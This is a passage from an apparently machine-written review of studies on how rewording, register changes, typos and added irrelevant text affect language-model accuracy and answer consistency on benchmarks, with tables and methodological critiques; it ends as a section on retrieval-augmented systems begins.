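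Measuring accessibility can take no more model calls than an ordinary test that asks every question once, if only half of the benchmark's questions are asked, each in two wordings. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, this method estimated mean accessibility, Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within 5 points at least 95% of the time for every model.

### Flips without any rewording

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put irrelevant text, usually about 10,000 tokens of made-up words, before unchanged questions. They tested eight models on four benchmarks, including a checked version of SimpleQA, and collected 20 answers to each question with the extra text and 20 without it.

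For each question, they computed the change in the share of right answers, $\Delta_i$. The average of these changes is the change in accuracy. They define instability as the average size of the change, regardless of direction:

$$\text{Instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

They also report the average drop among the tenth of the questions that suffered most. These are some of their results on SimpleQA, in percentage points:

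| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |

Mistral-Large-3's overall accuracy falls by less than 2 points, but on its worst tenth of questions the chance of a right answer falls by about half. The overall drop is small because gains on other questions offset most of that loss.

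Both measures need a correction for noise. A model with an even chance of answering a question correctly might, by chance, get 12 of 20 right in one batch and 9 in the next. These differences cancel in an ordinary average, but not when their signs are ignored. Zhang and colleagues estimated the noise by drawing both batches from the answers without extra text, then subtracted it. For GPT-5.5 on SimpleQA, with 20 answers per condition, the uncorrected instability was 6.1 points, of which 3.7 were noise.

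The drop in the worst tenth of questions needs the correction even more, because picking the questions with the largest measured drops also picks those whose drops chance exaggerated most. As a check, the researchers used half of the answers to find the worst questions and the other half to measure the drop, which was still 58.0 points for Mistral-Large-3.

The affected questions differed from model to model. On SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, while two halves of the same model's data correlated at 0.60 on average. The changes were therefore repeatable within each model, but one model's failures did not predict another's. Questions that LLM judges flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to change than the rest.

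On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, adding as few as 10 tokens of made-up words noticeably changed some answers. Adding "hey" and "again" to a question could therefore change a few answers simply by altering the text, whether or not the model responds to casual language. Comparing the casual version with a neutral rewrite controls for this, provided the rewrite changes the text about as much as the casual wording does.

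### Earlier indices

Researchers proposed several measures of prompt sensitivity in 2024, mostly for changes to instructions. *State of What Art?* (2024) compared models by their average and maximum performance over many versions of an instruction. The maximum is useful to a developer who can test many prompts and keep the best, but less useful to someone who asks a question once.

In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on four benchmarks with 12 instruction templates, and measured sensitivity to the prompt on each question. Their PromptSensiScore is the share of prompt pairs in which one prompt gets a right answer and the other a wrong one, calculated for each question and then averaged. With right-or-wrong marking, this score equals Access@2 minus Reliable@2 when both are estimated by counting pairs. In the earlier example, Model A scores 0 and Model B scores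 0.5.

The PromptSensiScore makes sense only alongside accuracy, because it doesn't separate good models from bad ones. A model that gets 90% of the wordings of every question right scores 0.18, and so does one that gets 10% right. Zhuo and colleagues generally treat a score below 0.1 as a sign of robustness, but a model that gets only 5% of the wordings of every question right would also score below 0.1.

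Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, left correctness out altogether. Their index measures how much the probability of a reply changes when the model receives a different prompt with the same intent. If $y_j$ is the model's reply to prompt $x_j$, the change when another prompt $x_i$ takes its place is

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\big|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\big|}{L_j},$$

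where $L_j$ is the number of tokens in the reply. The sensitivity $\psi$ is the average of $d_{ij}$ over all ordered pairs of different prompts. Suppose a model answers "Sydney", a single token, to two wordings of the question about Australia's capital, with probability 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. The flip rate is zero and consistency is perfect, but $\psi$ is $|\log(0.6/0.9)| = 0.41$. The index can thus detect that a model has become less sure before its answer changes.

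The index also depends strongly on the form of the reply. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, it was 1.11 across templates and 0.11 across paraphrases. A template that calls for a letter makes a written-out answer improbable, and a template that calls for a written-out answer makes a letter improbable, so much of the 1.11 may reflect format rather than knowledge. Like probability marking, the index is often unusable with closed models.

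## What plain rewording does to accuracy

The simplest test of whether wording matters is to reword a question without aiming at any particular register, and researchers tried this before chatbots were widely used. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as a person's birthplace or the network that first showed a television series. Models of the time, such as Google's BERT, filled in blanks instead of answering questions, so a consistent model would complete "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ..." with the same network.

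The models had to choose from a list of possible answers for each kind of fact, which made the task easier. Graduate students checked a sample of the paraphrases and accepted 95.5% of them. Even so, the most consistent model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both paraphrases in only 61% of pairs. It was more consistent on facts it got right at least once (65%) than on facts it never got right (48%).

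Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, cleaned up ParaRel and tested newer models. Some facts in the original had two entries with different answers, such as Sony and Nintendo for the maker of the SNES-CD, a games device. On the cleaned data, larger models did better, and so did Atlas, a much smaller model that looks up passages in Wikipedia before it answers.

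| Model | Parameters (numbers set in training) | Right on the original pattern | Same answer to a pair of patterns | Right on every pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.3 billion | 48% | 60% | 29% |
| LLaMA 7B | 7 billion | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA 65B | 65 billion | 75% | 71% | 43% |
| Atlas-base, with Wikipedia | 0.3 billion | 80% | 74% | 42% |

ParaRel caused some of the inconsistency. A model that completes one pattern with "Glasgow" and another with "Scotland" counts as inconsistent, even though both answers are correct for a person born in Glasgow. Some patterns are clumsy, as in "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh", and these affected the consistency of every model. Both studies measured accuracy only on the original pattern, so the table doesn't show whether rewording lowers accuracy on average.

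### Average losses on benchmark questions

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, by Lunardi and three colleagues, applied the same idea to multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and the harder part of ARC. The researchers then gave 34 models the original questions and the paraphrases, with the answer options unchanged. Across the six wordings of a question, a model on average chose more than one option for 15–30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. It chose three or four different options for under 6% of the questions on every benchmark.

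Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. The researchers assembled 1,000 versions of each benchmark, picking one wording of each question at random, and compared each model's original score with the middle half of its 1,000 scores. On MMLU, the original score was above that range for 28 models, inside it for five and below it for one. The models' ranking barely changed, with rank correlations above 0.9 on every benchmark.

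These counts don't show how much accuracy the models lost. With thousands of questions per benchmark, picking wordings at random barely changes the total score, so the middle half of the scores probably spans well under a point. A model's score on the original wording could be above that range even if rewording lowered its accuracy by only a few tenths of a point. The paper reports an average accuracy of 54% across all models on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. The average on the original wording is 59% if every benchmark counts equally and 55% if every question does. The paper doesn't state which average the 54% is, so the typical loss could be nearly 5 points or only about 1.

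Lunardi and colleagues treat the equal scores on the first and fifth paraphrases as evidence that the paraphrases mean the same as the originals. Equal scores show only that the two paraphrases are about equally hard. The same model wrote both from the same prompt, so a fault in all five paraphrases would lower both scores together.

The prompt could well have caused such a fault. It tells the paraphrasing model to complete sentence fragments "in a natural way", but HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, consists of unfinished passages that test whether a model can choose the right ending. A paraphraser that finishes the passage may supply a wrong ending or give away the right one. The prompt also says to avoid negations, which is hard to do with a question like "Which of these is not a mammal?" The researchers left manual checks of the paraphrases for later work.

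The weakest models distort the consistency figures. Six of the 34 models score between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, and the scores of four of those six match one another on all six benchmarks, to the nearest percentage point. These four come from three developers and range from 0.56 to about 7 billion parameters, so equal ability is an unlikely explanation. They more likely pick the same option number for every question, which would make their score on each benchmark the share of questions for which that option is correct.

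A model that always picks option 1 never changes its answer when the wording changes. This would explain why accuracy and consistency were negatively correlated (−0.51) among models with up to 15 billion parameters but positively correlated (0.79) among larger ones, a result that puzzled the researchers. Such models also inflate the average consistency. If the six weakest models are perfectly consistent, the other 28 gave a single answer to only about 64–82% of the questions on average, compared with 70–85% for all 34.

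Faghih and colleagues checked their paraphrases against human judgments and had the models answer in their own words, which rules out always picking the same option. *Same Question, Different Answers* gives each model's accuracy on the original wording and its average over all the wordings. Averaging the changes over the 13 models gives:

| Benchmark | Average change in accuracy | Range over the 13 models |
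|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | −0.7 points | −2.4 to +0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | −0.6 points | −3.9 to +2.9 |
| GSM8K | −5.2 points | −6.4 to −3.3 |
| MATH-500 | −2.9 points | −7.3 to +3.2 |

(The wordings include the original, which makes the changes slightly smaller.)

Rewording therefore lowered accuracy only slightly on the two factual benchmarks, but by several points on arithmetic word problems. The SimpleQA figure is weak evidence on its own, because nine of the models answered at most 5% of questions correctly before rewording, so their accuracy could not fall much. But GPT-4.1, which started at 38.3%, lost only 0.9 points. On TruthfulQA, most models started between 30% and 76%, and three of the 13 gained 1 point or more.

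On GSM8K, the accuracy loss shrinks from 5.2 points to 1.3 when each model is scored on its most common result across the wordings of a problem. A few bad wordings per problem therefore seem to cause most of the loss. Either the models do worse on those wordings, or the paraphraser lost information needed for the calculation and the checks missed it. A word problem has more numbers and conditions to lose than a simple factual question such as "What is the capital of Australia?"

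### Synonyms and sentence structure

Kostić and colleagues tried to separate the effect of vocabulary from that of grammar. They used Llama 3.3 70B to make two versions of each benchmark, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that kept the words but changed the sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Across 23 models, the synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.72 points, and the structural changes lowered it by 1.64. The researchers conclude that language models rely more on surface vocabulary than on an abstract grasp of grammar.

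The paper's own example gives reason to doubt the larger figure. The question is about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and the rewriting model changed the answer options as well as the question:

| Original | With synonyms |
|---|---|
| some motives are more imperative to survival than others | some motivations are more crucial to existence than others |
| A. Homeostatic regulation | A. Equilibrium regulation |
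| B. Goal-setting | B. Objective-establishing |
| C. Expectancy-value | C. Anticipation-benefit |
| D. Hierarchy of needs (correct) | D. Ladder of necessities (correct) |

The synonym version replaced "hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, with "ladder of necessities", and "expectancy-value", the name of a different theory, with "anticipation-benefit". Neither replacement is the name of a theory. A student who has learned what Maslow's theory is called can answer the original at once. The synonym version is a different and harder question, because the student has to work out that "ladder of necessities" stands for the familiar name, or reason that a ladder suggests an order of importance. The rewriting model was instructed to preserve specialist terms, but here it didn't. The version with changed sentence structure left all four options alone.

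The paper reports no human check of the rewordings, so readers cannot tell how many of the 15,858 questions have this problem. The 7.72 points combine the effects of synonyms in the question, synonyms in the options and terms that no longer mean anything.

The SQuAD results suggest that the answer options matter. For SQuAD, the rewriting model had instructions to leave the answer unchanged wherever it appeared in the passage. On a score that gives partial credit for overlapping answers, synonyms caused a drop of 3.38 points and changes of structure a drop of 2.72, so the difference between vocabulary and grammar almost disappeared. SQuAD is a different task, so this isn't proof. A good next experiment would be to rerun MMLU with synonyms in the question only.

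Synonym replacement can change many of the words in a question, while the structural edits change only the main clause of a sentence, and only when one of a short list of transformations applies. The structural edits may therefore have changed some questions very little, which would keep the 1.64 figure low.

Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models are less robust on MMLU, because the loss from synonyms rises with model size (a correlation of 0.84). But the smallest models had almost nothing to lose. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing would give, and a model that is guessing does just as well on any wording. A fairer comparison divides each loss by the model's lead over the 25% that guessing would give:

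| Model | Original accuracy | Loss from synonyms | Loss as a share of the lead over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 points | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 points | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 points | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 points | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 points | 17% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 86.1% | 9.7 points | 16% |

By this measure, the largest models in the table are slightly more robust than the small ones. Even without the adjustment, the pattern mostly comes from the weakest models. The 18 models that started above 60% each lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, and Qwen3 4B lost the same amount as GPT-OSS 120B, which is about 30 times its size. On SQuAD, where even small models do fairly well, the larger models lost less.

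### Wordings chosen because they break answers

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, to write equivalent questions that other models get wrong. They were not trying to measure typical rewording. The first stage of training rewarded paraphrases that an LLM judge accepted as equivalent and that differed from one another. The second stage rewarded a paraphrase only if a question-answering model also got it wrong.

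When the finished paraphraser reworded TruthfulQA questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered correctly, the model got 45.5% of them wrong after a single paraphrase and 85.8% wrong on at least one of five paraphrases. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports that the same model's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on part of the same benchmark.

Several differences between the studies help to explain this contrast. Yu and colleagues tested only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so they could record losses but not gains. The five-paraphrase figure is based on the worst of five results. The paraphraser was also instructed to use confusing styles that few people would use for a factual question, with suggestions such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language.

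The training seems to matter less than the instructions. Yu and colleagues gave the same instructions to models without the special training, and counted a broken answer only if the judge had accepted the paraphrase. Dividing the share of broken answers by the share of accepted paraphrases gives a rough idea of how destructive each paraphraser's valid wordings were:

| Paraphraser | Paraphrases accepted as equivalent | Right answers broken by one paraphrase | Broken per accepted paraphrase |
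|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 64.7% | 30.3% | about 47% |
| The same model after the first stage | 80.4% | 38.7% | about 48% |
| The same model fully trained | 87.5% | 45.5% | about 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3, untrained | 97.7% | 50.8% | about 52% |

The last column is approximate, because the acceptance rates cover all of TruthfulQA, not just the questions that Qwen2.5 7B got right. Still, training mainly taught the small model to write paraphrases that the judge would accept. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, did about as well with no special training.

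Yu and colleagues also trained a question-answering model, Qwen3 8B, on the paraphrases. They then tested it on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, using wordings written by DeepSeek-V3. The share of questions it got right in every wording rose from 5.7% to 18.3%, while the share it got right in at least one wording fell from 42.0% to 36.0%. Its average accuracy over all wordings rose from 21.6% to 26.3%. The training therefore mostly made the model more consistent on questions it could already answer in some wordings.

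Accuracy also looks much lower when a question counts as right only if the model answers every rewording correctly. Thakur and colleagues tested eight models with an average of about 20 rewordings per question, including "artist" and "farmer" versions and questions laid out like a computer program. GPT-OSS 20B scored 81.2% on the original MMLU questions. It got 23.4% right in every wording and 97.0% right in at least one. Much of that range comes from the number of rewordings tested. Across all the rewordings, 67% of problems changed between right and wrong at least once. Testing five rewordings picked at random caught 74% of those problems, and testing one caught 30%.

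Thakur and colleagues tested 32 kinds of edit to questions. Adding blank space, which changes no words, did the least damage but still made 11.7% of right answers wrong. Splitting the problem into smaller questions did the most, making 48.9% wrong. Each prompt was run only once, so some of the 11.7% comes from answers varying between runs of the same prompt.

They also found that strong models lose more answers to rewording than they gain, while weak models may gain more than they lose. This is partly because strong models start with few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to lose. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, got 94.8% of the GSM8K problems right in the original wording, so it could gain at most 5.2 points and lose as many as 94.8. The result therefore doesn't show that strong models are more sensitive to wording.

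### When answers change but accuracy doesn't

In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions about microscope images of tumors. Paraphrasing the questions did not detectably change any model's accuracy, but it changed 8–23% of the answers. Also changing the sentence that introduces the question raised the share to 25%.

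The study does not show how many of these changes were gains and losses that canceled out and how many were switches between wrong options. It is also a poor guide to factual recall. On a larger set of similar questions, one of the models, SlideChat, scored 74.8% with the image and 74.4% without it, so it was hardly using the image. Even changes that cancel out would matter to a doctor, since two wordings of the same question about a patient could lead to different diagnoses.

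Rewording can also turn wrong answers into right ones. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) gave models 30 paraphrases of each question, also varied the instructions and decoding, and separated the wrong answers that some version corrected from those that none did. The typical correctable question was answered correctly in only 17% of its paraphrases by a Gemma model and 13% by a Llama model. Someone who gets a wrong answer and rewords the question once will therefore usually get another wrong answer. Some of the corrections may be lucky guesses.

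The labels depend on how many paraphrases the researchers try, because a model can answer one more paraphrase correctly after getting all the others wrong. Kim and colleagues found that the labels settle at about ten paraphrases and then agree well with the labels from all 30.

Faghih and colleagues tried to use this effect by having models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them. Six of seven models gave more right answers, while GPT-4o did worse. The gains were small, and some models also gave many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined to answer far fewer questions. GPT-4.1's right answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong ones.

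### Results on newer models

Most of these experiments used small or older models. Yu and colleagues included GPT-5, which proved much harder to break than the rest. These are its results with the fully trained paraphraser (PopQA is another set of short factual questions):

| Benchmark | GPT-5's original accuracy | Right answers broken by one paraphrase | Broken by at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
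| SimpleQuestions | 54.9% | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| PopQA | 69.5% | 8.3% | 17.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 82.8% | 6.2% | 14.6% |

On TruthfulQA, the same paraphraser broke 41.7% of DeepSeek-V3's right answers with a single paraphrase.

GPT-5's losses are small enough that errors by the judge could account for many of them. The judge accepted 87.5% of single paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions, while human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. If the judge wrongly accepted four or five paraphrases in every 100 that changed the question's meaning, and GPT-5 answered most of those differently, little of its 6.2% loss would remain. The sample is too small to settle this, and the paper compares only overall acceptance rates, not whether the judge and the annotators rejected the same paraphrases.

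The evidence on other recent models is harder to use. GPT-5 mini lost 9.3 points on MMLU in the synonym test, but that test also reworded the answer options. Faghih and colleagues included GPT-5.4 Mini in their accessibility study. Its clearest result was on software tool use, where it matched the tiny Qwen-3 1.7B on mean accessibility but scored 9.6 points higher on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points lower on Access@5.

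*FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on reworded questions about mathematical theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 86% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only half of the theorems. DeepSeek V3 scored 96.4% and was consistent on 82%. However, the paper opens with a pair of questions that are not equivalent. The first is whether √x > 0 for every real number x, and the second is whether 0 ≤ √x for any real x. The paper follows the conventions of Lean, a program for checking proofs, in which the square root of a negative number is 0. Under that rule, the answer to the first question is no, because √0 is not greater than 0, and the answer to the second is yes. A test that treats the questions as equivalent would mark a model as inconsistent for answering both correctly.

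## What formal, casual and terse wording do to accuracy

Rewriting a question in another register changes both its words and its style. Rewording alone lowers accuracy slightly on factual benchmarks and by several points on arithmetic, so only the loss beyond that can be due to style. Hu and colleagues made the widest comparison of formal, casual and terse wordings of the same questions, to find out whether people get better answers by typing to a model or by talking to it.

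### Casual speech and prepared talks

The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4. Three of the six benchmarks contain arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and two rebuilt versions of it), and HumanEval contains programming tasks. The other two are multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Each model answered the original questions and 17 edited versions of them five times, with different random seeds, and the researchers compared each answer to an edited question with the same model's answer to the original.

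Qwen2.5 7B, itself one of the tested models, did the rewriting. It turned each question into a transcript of casual speech, as on a podcast, and into a transcript of a prepared talk. It then compressed the casual transcript into a short textbook question. Simple rules made other edits directly to the original. One word problem begins like this in five of the versions:

| Version | Opening |
|---|---|
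| Original | Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week. |
| Casual speech | um, so, like, if Miguel, uh, uses two pads of paper, you know |
| Prepared talk | So, Miguel uses two pads of paper each week. |
| Some small words dropped | Miguel uses 2 pads of paper week. |
| Lower case, no punctuation | miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week |

Few people type "um", so the casual version is an extreme stand-in for a casual typed question. These are the average changes in accuracy over the five models, in percentage points:

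| Version | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original | 32.6% | 58.6% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| Prepared talk | −1.7 | −1.2 | −2.6 | −1.5 |
| Casual speech | −1.6 | −4.1 | −5.7 | −6.2 |
| Casual speech, tidied into plain English | −1.2 | −2.5 | −6.6 | −6.3 |
| Casual speech, compressed | −1.3 | −2.6 | −26.3 | −14.4 |
| Fillers added to the original | −1.9 | −3.6 | −3.4 | −3.0 |
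| Some small words dropped | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Lower case, no punctuation | −0.1 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −4.5 |

Relative to the starting score, casual speech lowers accuracy by 5% on MMLU-Pro, 7% on TruthfulQA and 8% on GSM8K. The drop in percentage points is larger on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, than on the two multiple-choice tests, but the models also started with higher scores there. Only compression has a clearly different effect across the tasks, lowering accuracy by about 4% of the starting score on each multiple-choice test and by 37% on GSM8K.

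The smallest losses could be due to chance. If the 25 combinations of model and seed are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the loss from casual speech on MMLU-Pro is about 0.2 to 3.0 points, and the interval for compression includes zero. The combinations aren't fully independent, so the real intervals are wider. Repeat noise (7.5% of answers in this study) makes these averages less precise but shouldn't create a loss.

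The study has no neutral rewrite made directly from the original, so the closest substitute is to compare casual speech with a prepared talk, since the same model wrote both from the same questions. Accuracy was lower with casual speech by 2.9 points on TruthfulQA and 3.1 points on GSM8K, with no real difference on MMLU-Pro. These gaps are a better estimate of how much casual style lowers accuracy than the full losses of 4.1 and 5.7 points.

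Results for the tidied version also suggest that casual tone alone does not explain the drop in accuracy. Turning the casual transcript back into plain English should have removed any effect of tone, but it recovered only 1.6 of the 4.1 points lost on TruthfulQA and nothing on GSM8K. Either the casual rewrite had already lost information that tidying could not restore, or the models do worse on any version that departs from the original.

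Fillers explain only part of the accuracy lost with casual wording. Adding them to the original questions lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average across the six benchmarks. Deleting them from the casual transcripts didn't help, as the loss was 4.8 points without them and 4.6 with them. In Llama 3.1 8B, fillers' share of attention (the weight a model gives to each token it has read) rose about sixfold in casual questions but stayed under 2%.

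Hu and colleagues examined 20 arithmetic problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved in the original wording but not in casual speech. In 11 cases, the model misread how the facts fit together. One problem has two DVDs that can each be played 1,000 times and have already been played 356 and 135 times. In the original wording, the model worked out how many plays were left on each DVD and got a total of 1,509. In the casual version, which ran the facts together in one long sentence, it applied a single limit of 1,000 to both DVDs together and got 509. In five other cases, the model did the intermediate steps correctly but answered the wrong final question. None of the 20 failures was an arithmetic error.

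Casual speech lowers accuracy less on multiple-choice questions, possibly because plain factual questions have fewer facts to mix up. The study can't confirm this because all its knowledge tests were multiple-choice, and all its tests without answer options were arithmetic or programming. Testing on a benchmark such as SimpleQA, which has factual questions without options, would show whether the kind of question or the form of the answer makes the difference.

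### Dropping words and compressing content

Of the two terse edits, dropping grammatical words changed accuracy by less than a point on every benchmark, while compression was the most damaging edit in the study. But dropping words was also a much milder edit. It removed only every second article or preposition and kept the sentence structure, verbs and punctuation, which produced sentences like "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper week" rather than queries like "capital australia". The result therefore shows that models tolerate a few missing small words, but not how they handle keyword queries.

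Writing questions in lower case without punctuation, another feature of search queries, lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 points on TruthfulQA. The results of both edits suggest that the surface features of a typed query do little harm to multiple-choice accuracy. No edit combined these features with the removal of most grammatical words.

Most of the accuracy lost to compression was on tasks where each detail matters. Part of the loss came from changes in meaning. An LLM judge found that only 73% of the compressed questions kept their original meaning, compared with 89% of the casual transcripts and 94% of the prepared talks. Excluding the questions the judge rejected cuts the relative loss from 24.1% to 14.9%.

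The lower figure is uncertain for two reasons. Qwen2.5 7B judged its own rewrites and missed some errors. It had accepted all 20 of the failures described above, but in three of them the rewrite had changed the question's meaning. The filter also gives a strange result elsewhere. Moving the question ahead of the facts lowers accuracy by 3.0% over all the items but by 23.3% over the items that the judge accepted. The paper does not explain this difference. The judge may have accepted only a few unusual items, or the 23.3% figure may be a misprint.

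The rewriter had also processed the compressed questions twice, first to turn them into casual speech and then to shorten them. Errors from the first pass would carry over into the second. Writing a short question from scratch avoids this problem, so 14.9% is probably too high for questions that people deliberately and carefully keep short.

Hu and colleagues argue that the share of the original question's tokens that survive an edit explains most of the differences between edits. Across the 18 edits they compared, token survival had a correlation of 0.79 with the change in accuracy. The number of new tokens an edit added was much more weakly correlated with that change (−0.28).

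| Edit | Original tokens that survive | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with others that sound the same | 99.0% | −0.3 points |
| Moving the question to the front | 95.7% | −1.8 points |
| Adding fillers | 94.7% | −2.6 points |
| Dropping some small words | 94.2% | −0.2 points |
| Compressing | 52.1% | −15.3 points |

Leaving out compression raises the correlation to 0.82, so compression alone doesn't create the pattern. But an edit that replaces more of the question is more likely to change its meaning, so token survival may partly reflect how much the meaning changed. Typing errors also don't fit the account well. Swapping two letters probably breaks up a word's tokens about as badly as replacing one. Yet with 15.7% of characters changed, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping neighboring letters or doubling them lowered it by 2.4.

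### New problems, thinking time and training

Hu and colleagues used two rebuilt versions of GSM8K to check whether memorized wordings explain the loss in accuracy. GSM-Symbolic keeps the structure of GSM8K's problems but changes the names and numbers, and GSM1k contains new problems written in the same style. The six spoken-style edits lowered accuracy by an average of 9.0 points on GSM8K, 8.8 on GSM-Symbolic and 7.1 on GSM1k.

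Hu and colleagues conclude that about 79% of the loss remains on the new problems in GSM1k. The models also started lower there, at 65.1% against 71.8% on GSM8K. As a share of the starting score, the loss is 10.9% on GSM1k and 12.5% on GSM8K, so about 87% of it remains. Contamination therefore explains little of the loss on arithmetic. The study has no rebuilt version of TruthfulQA or MMLU-Pro, so it remains unclear how much contamination explains the loss on factual questions.

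One experiment tested whether time to think helps. Qwen3 8B answered 164 GSM8K problems with its reasoning mode off and then on:

| Version | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.7% | 88.4% |
| Prepared talk | 74.4% | 84.1% |
| Casual speech | 72.3% | 82.9% |
| Compressed | 51.7% | 54.9% |
| Typing errors (a neighboring key) | 71.9% | 86.6% |

Reasoning cut the gap for typing errors from 6.8 points to 1.8, but barely changed it for casual speech (6.4 to 5.5) or a prepared talk (4.3 with and without reasoning). Hu and colleagues report that compression gets worse with reasoning, since its gap grows from 27.0 to 33.5 points. However, accuracy on the compressed questions also rose, though less than on the originals, as one would expect if some compressed questions no longer contained what the model needed. The test used 164 problems and a single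 model, so small differences mean little.

Training didn't solve the problem. The researchers took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly and trained it to give the same answers to reworded versions. Strong training raised its accuracy on the versions in casual speech from 57.2% to 58.3% but cut its accuracy on the original wording from 60.9% to 58.0%. Mild training improved accuracy on neither set.

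Accuracy stayed level until about 12% of the words contained a typing error, then fell quickly. Putting three errors in each of a fifth of the words lowered accuracy about twice as much as putting one error in each of half the words, because a reader can guess a word with one wrong letter from its context but not a word with three. An ordinary casual message with one or two typing errors is probably below the 12% threshold.

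All the tested models are small, and Hu and colleagues warn against applying the sizes of these effects to a frontier assistant.

### A thousand ways to tell a story

Truong and colleagues tested many more styles with their 1,200 personas, using the Standard American English rewrite as the control. They ran ten open models, from Gemma 3 1B to the 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout, on three benchmarks. CoQA has short questions about a story, CosmosQA has multiple-choice questions that require common-sense reasoning about a passage, and DS-1000 has problems to solve in Python code.

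The published rewriting prompt includes the passage but not the question. In the paper's example, a persona retells the story and the question stays the same. On CoQA and CosmosQA, the study therefore seems to measure how the style of the background text affects answers, rather than the style of the question.

The headline result compares the quarter of personas on which the models did best with the quarter on which they did worst. The paper gives the differences as 20, 11 and 28 percentage points on CoQA, CosmosQA and DS-1000, but these must be relative changes. The chart behind them has a relative scale, and the paper's own example rules out points:

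| Benchmark | Reported difference | Qwen3 32B's scores | Fall in score | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 20 | 0.14 to 0.12 | 0.02 | 14% |
| CosmosQA | 11 | 0.78 to 0.73 | 0.05 | 6% |
| DS-1000 | 28 | 0.18 to 0.12 | 0.06 | 33% |

The 28% drop must be relative, because a model that scores 18% can't lose 28 points. In absolute terms, Qwen3 32B lost 5 points of accuracy on CosmosQA and 6 on DS-1000. The CoQA score measures how similar the reply is to the stored answer rather than accuracy, and it is low even on the original passages, at about 0.35.

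Choosing the best and worst quarters after seeing the results also exaggerates the gap. Agreement between models shows how much of the pattern is real. On CoQA, personas that lowered one model's scores tended to lower the others' too (an average correlation of 0.84). The correlation was 0.44 on DS-1000 and only 0.07 on CosmosQA, so hardly any style there lowered scores across models in general.

Fourteen personas did badly on all three benchmarks for at least six of the ten models. Nine of them were described as having less than a high school education, and four as elderly. Truong and colleagues link low scores to simpler, more hedged writing, but their measurements of the CoQA passages give reason for doubt:

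| | Best personas | Worst personas | Standard English rewrite | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School grade needed to read it | 11.5 | 8.1 | 11.9 | 8.8 |
| Hedging words per passage | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.06 | 1.83 |

The original passages are nearly as simple as the worst rewrites and contain more hedging. The Standard English rewrite is the most academic of the four, which makes it an odd choice of neutral baseline. Comparing the personas with it means comparing simple rewrites with rather formal ones.

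Lost detail, like the missing month in the story about the neighbor's daughter, could produce the same pattern, since a passage in CoQA has to support 10 to 25 questions. In the main analysis, the researchers kept a rewritten passage if it still supported at least 75% of its questions. Keeping only the supported questions made no meaningful difference, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the checking model, Gemma 3 27B, had wrongly accepted 13% of deliberately altered answers, so some unsupported questions probably remained.

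Their main example of a failure is debatable too. The narrator of the story can say only "hello" in Chinese, then starts to learn more, beginning with "thank you". Asked for the first phrase the narrator learns, the model replied "ni hao", which means hello. This was marked wrong, though it is a defensible answer to either version of the story.

### When the system looks things up first

Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents and give the model what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In these systems, the wording of a question can cause the search to miss the right document or the model to misuse a document that the search has found.

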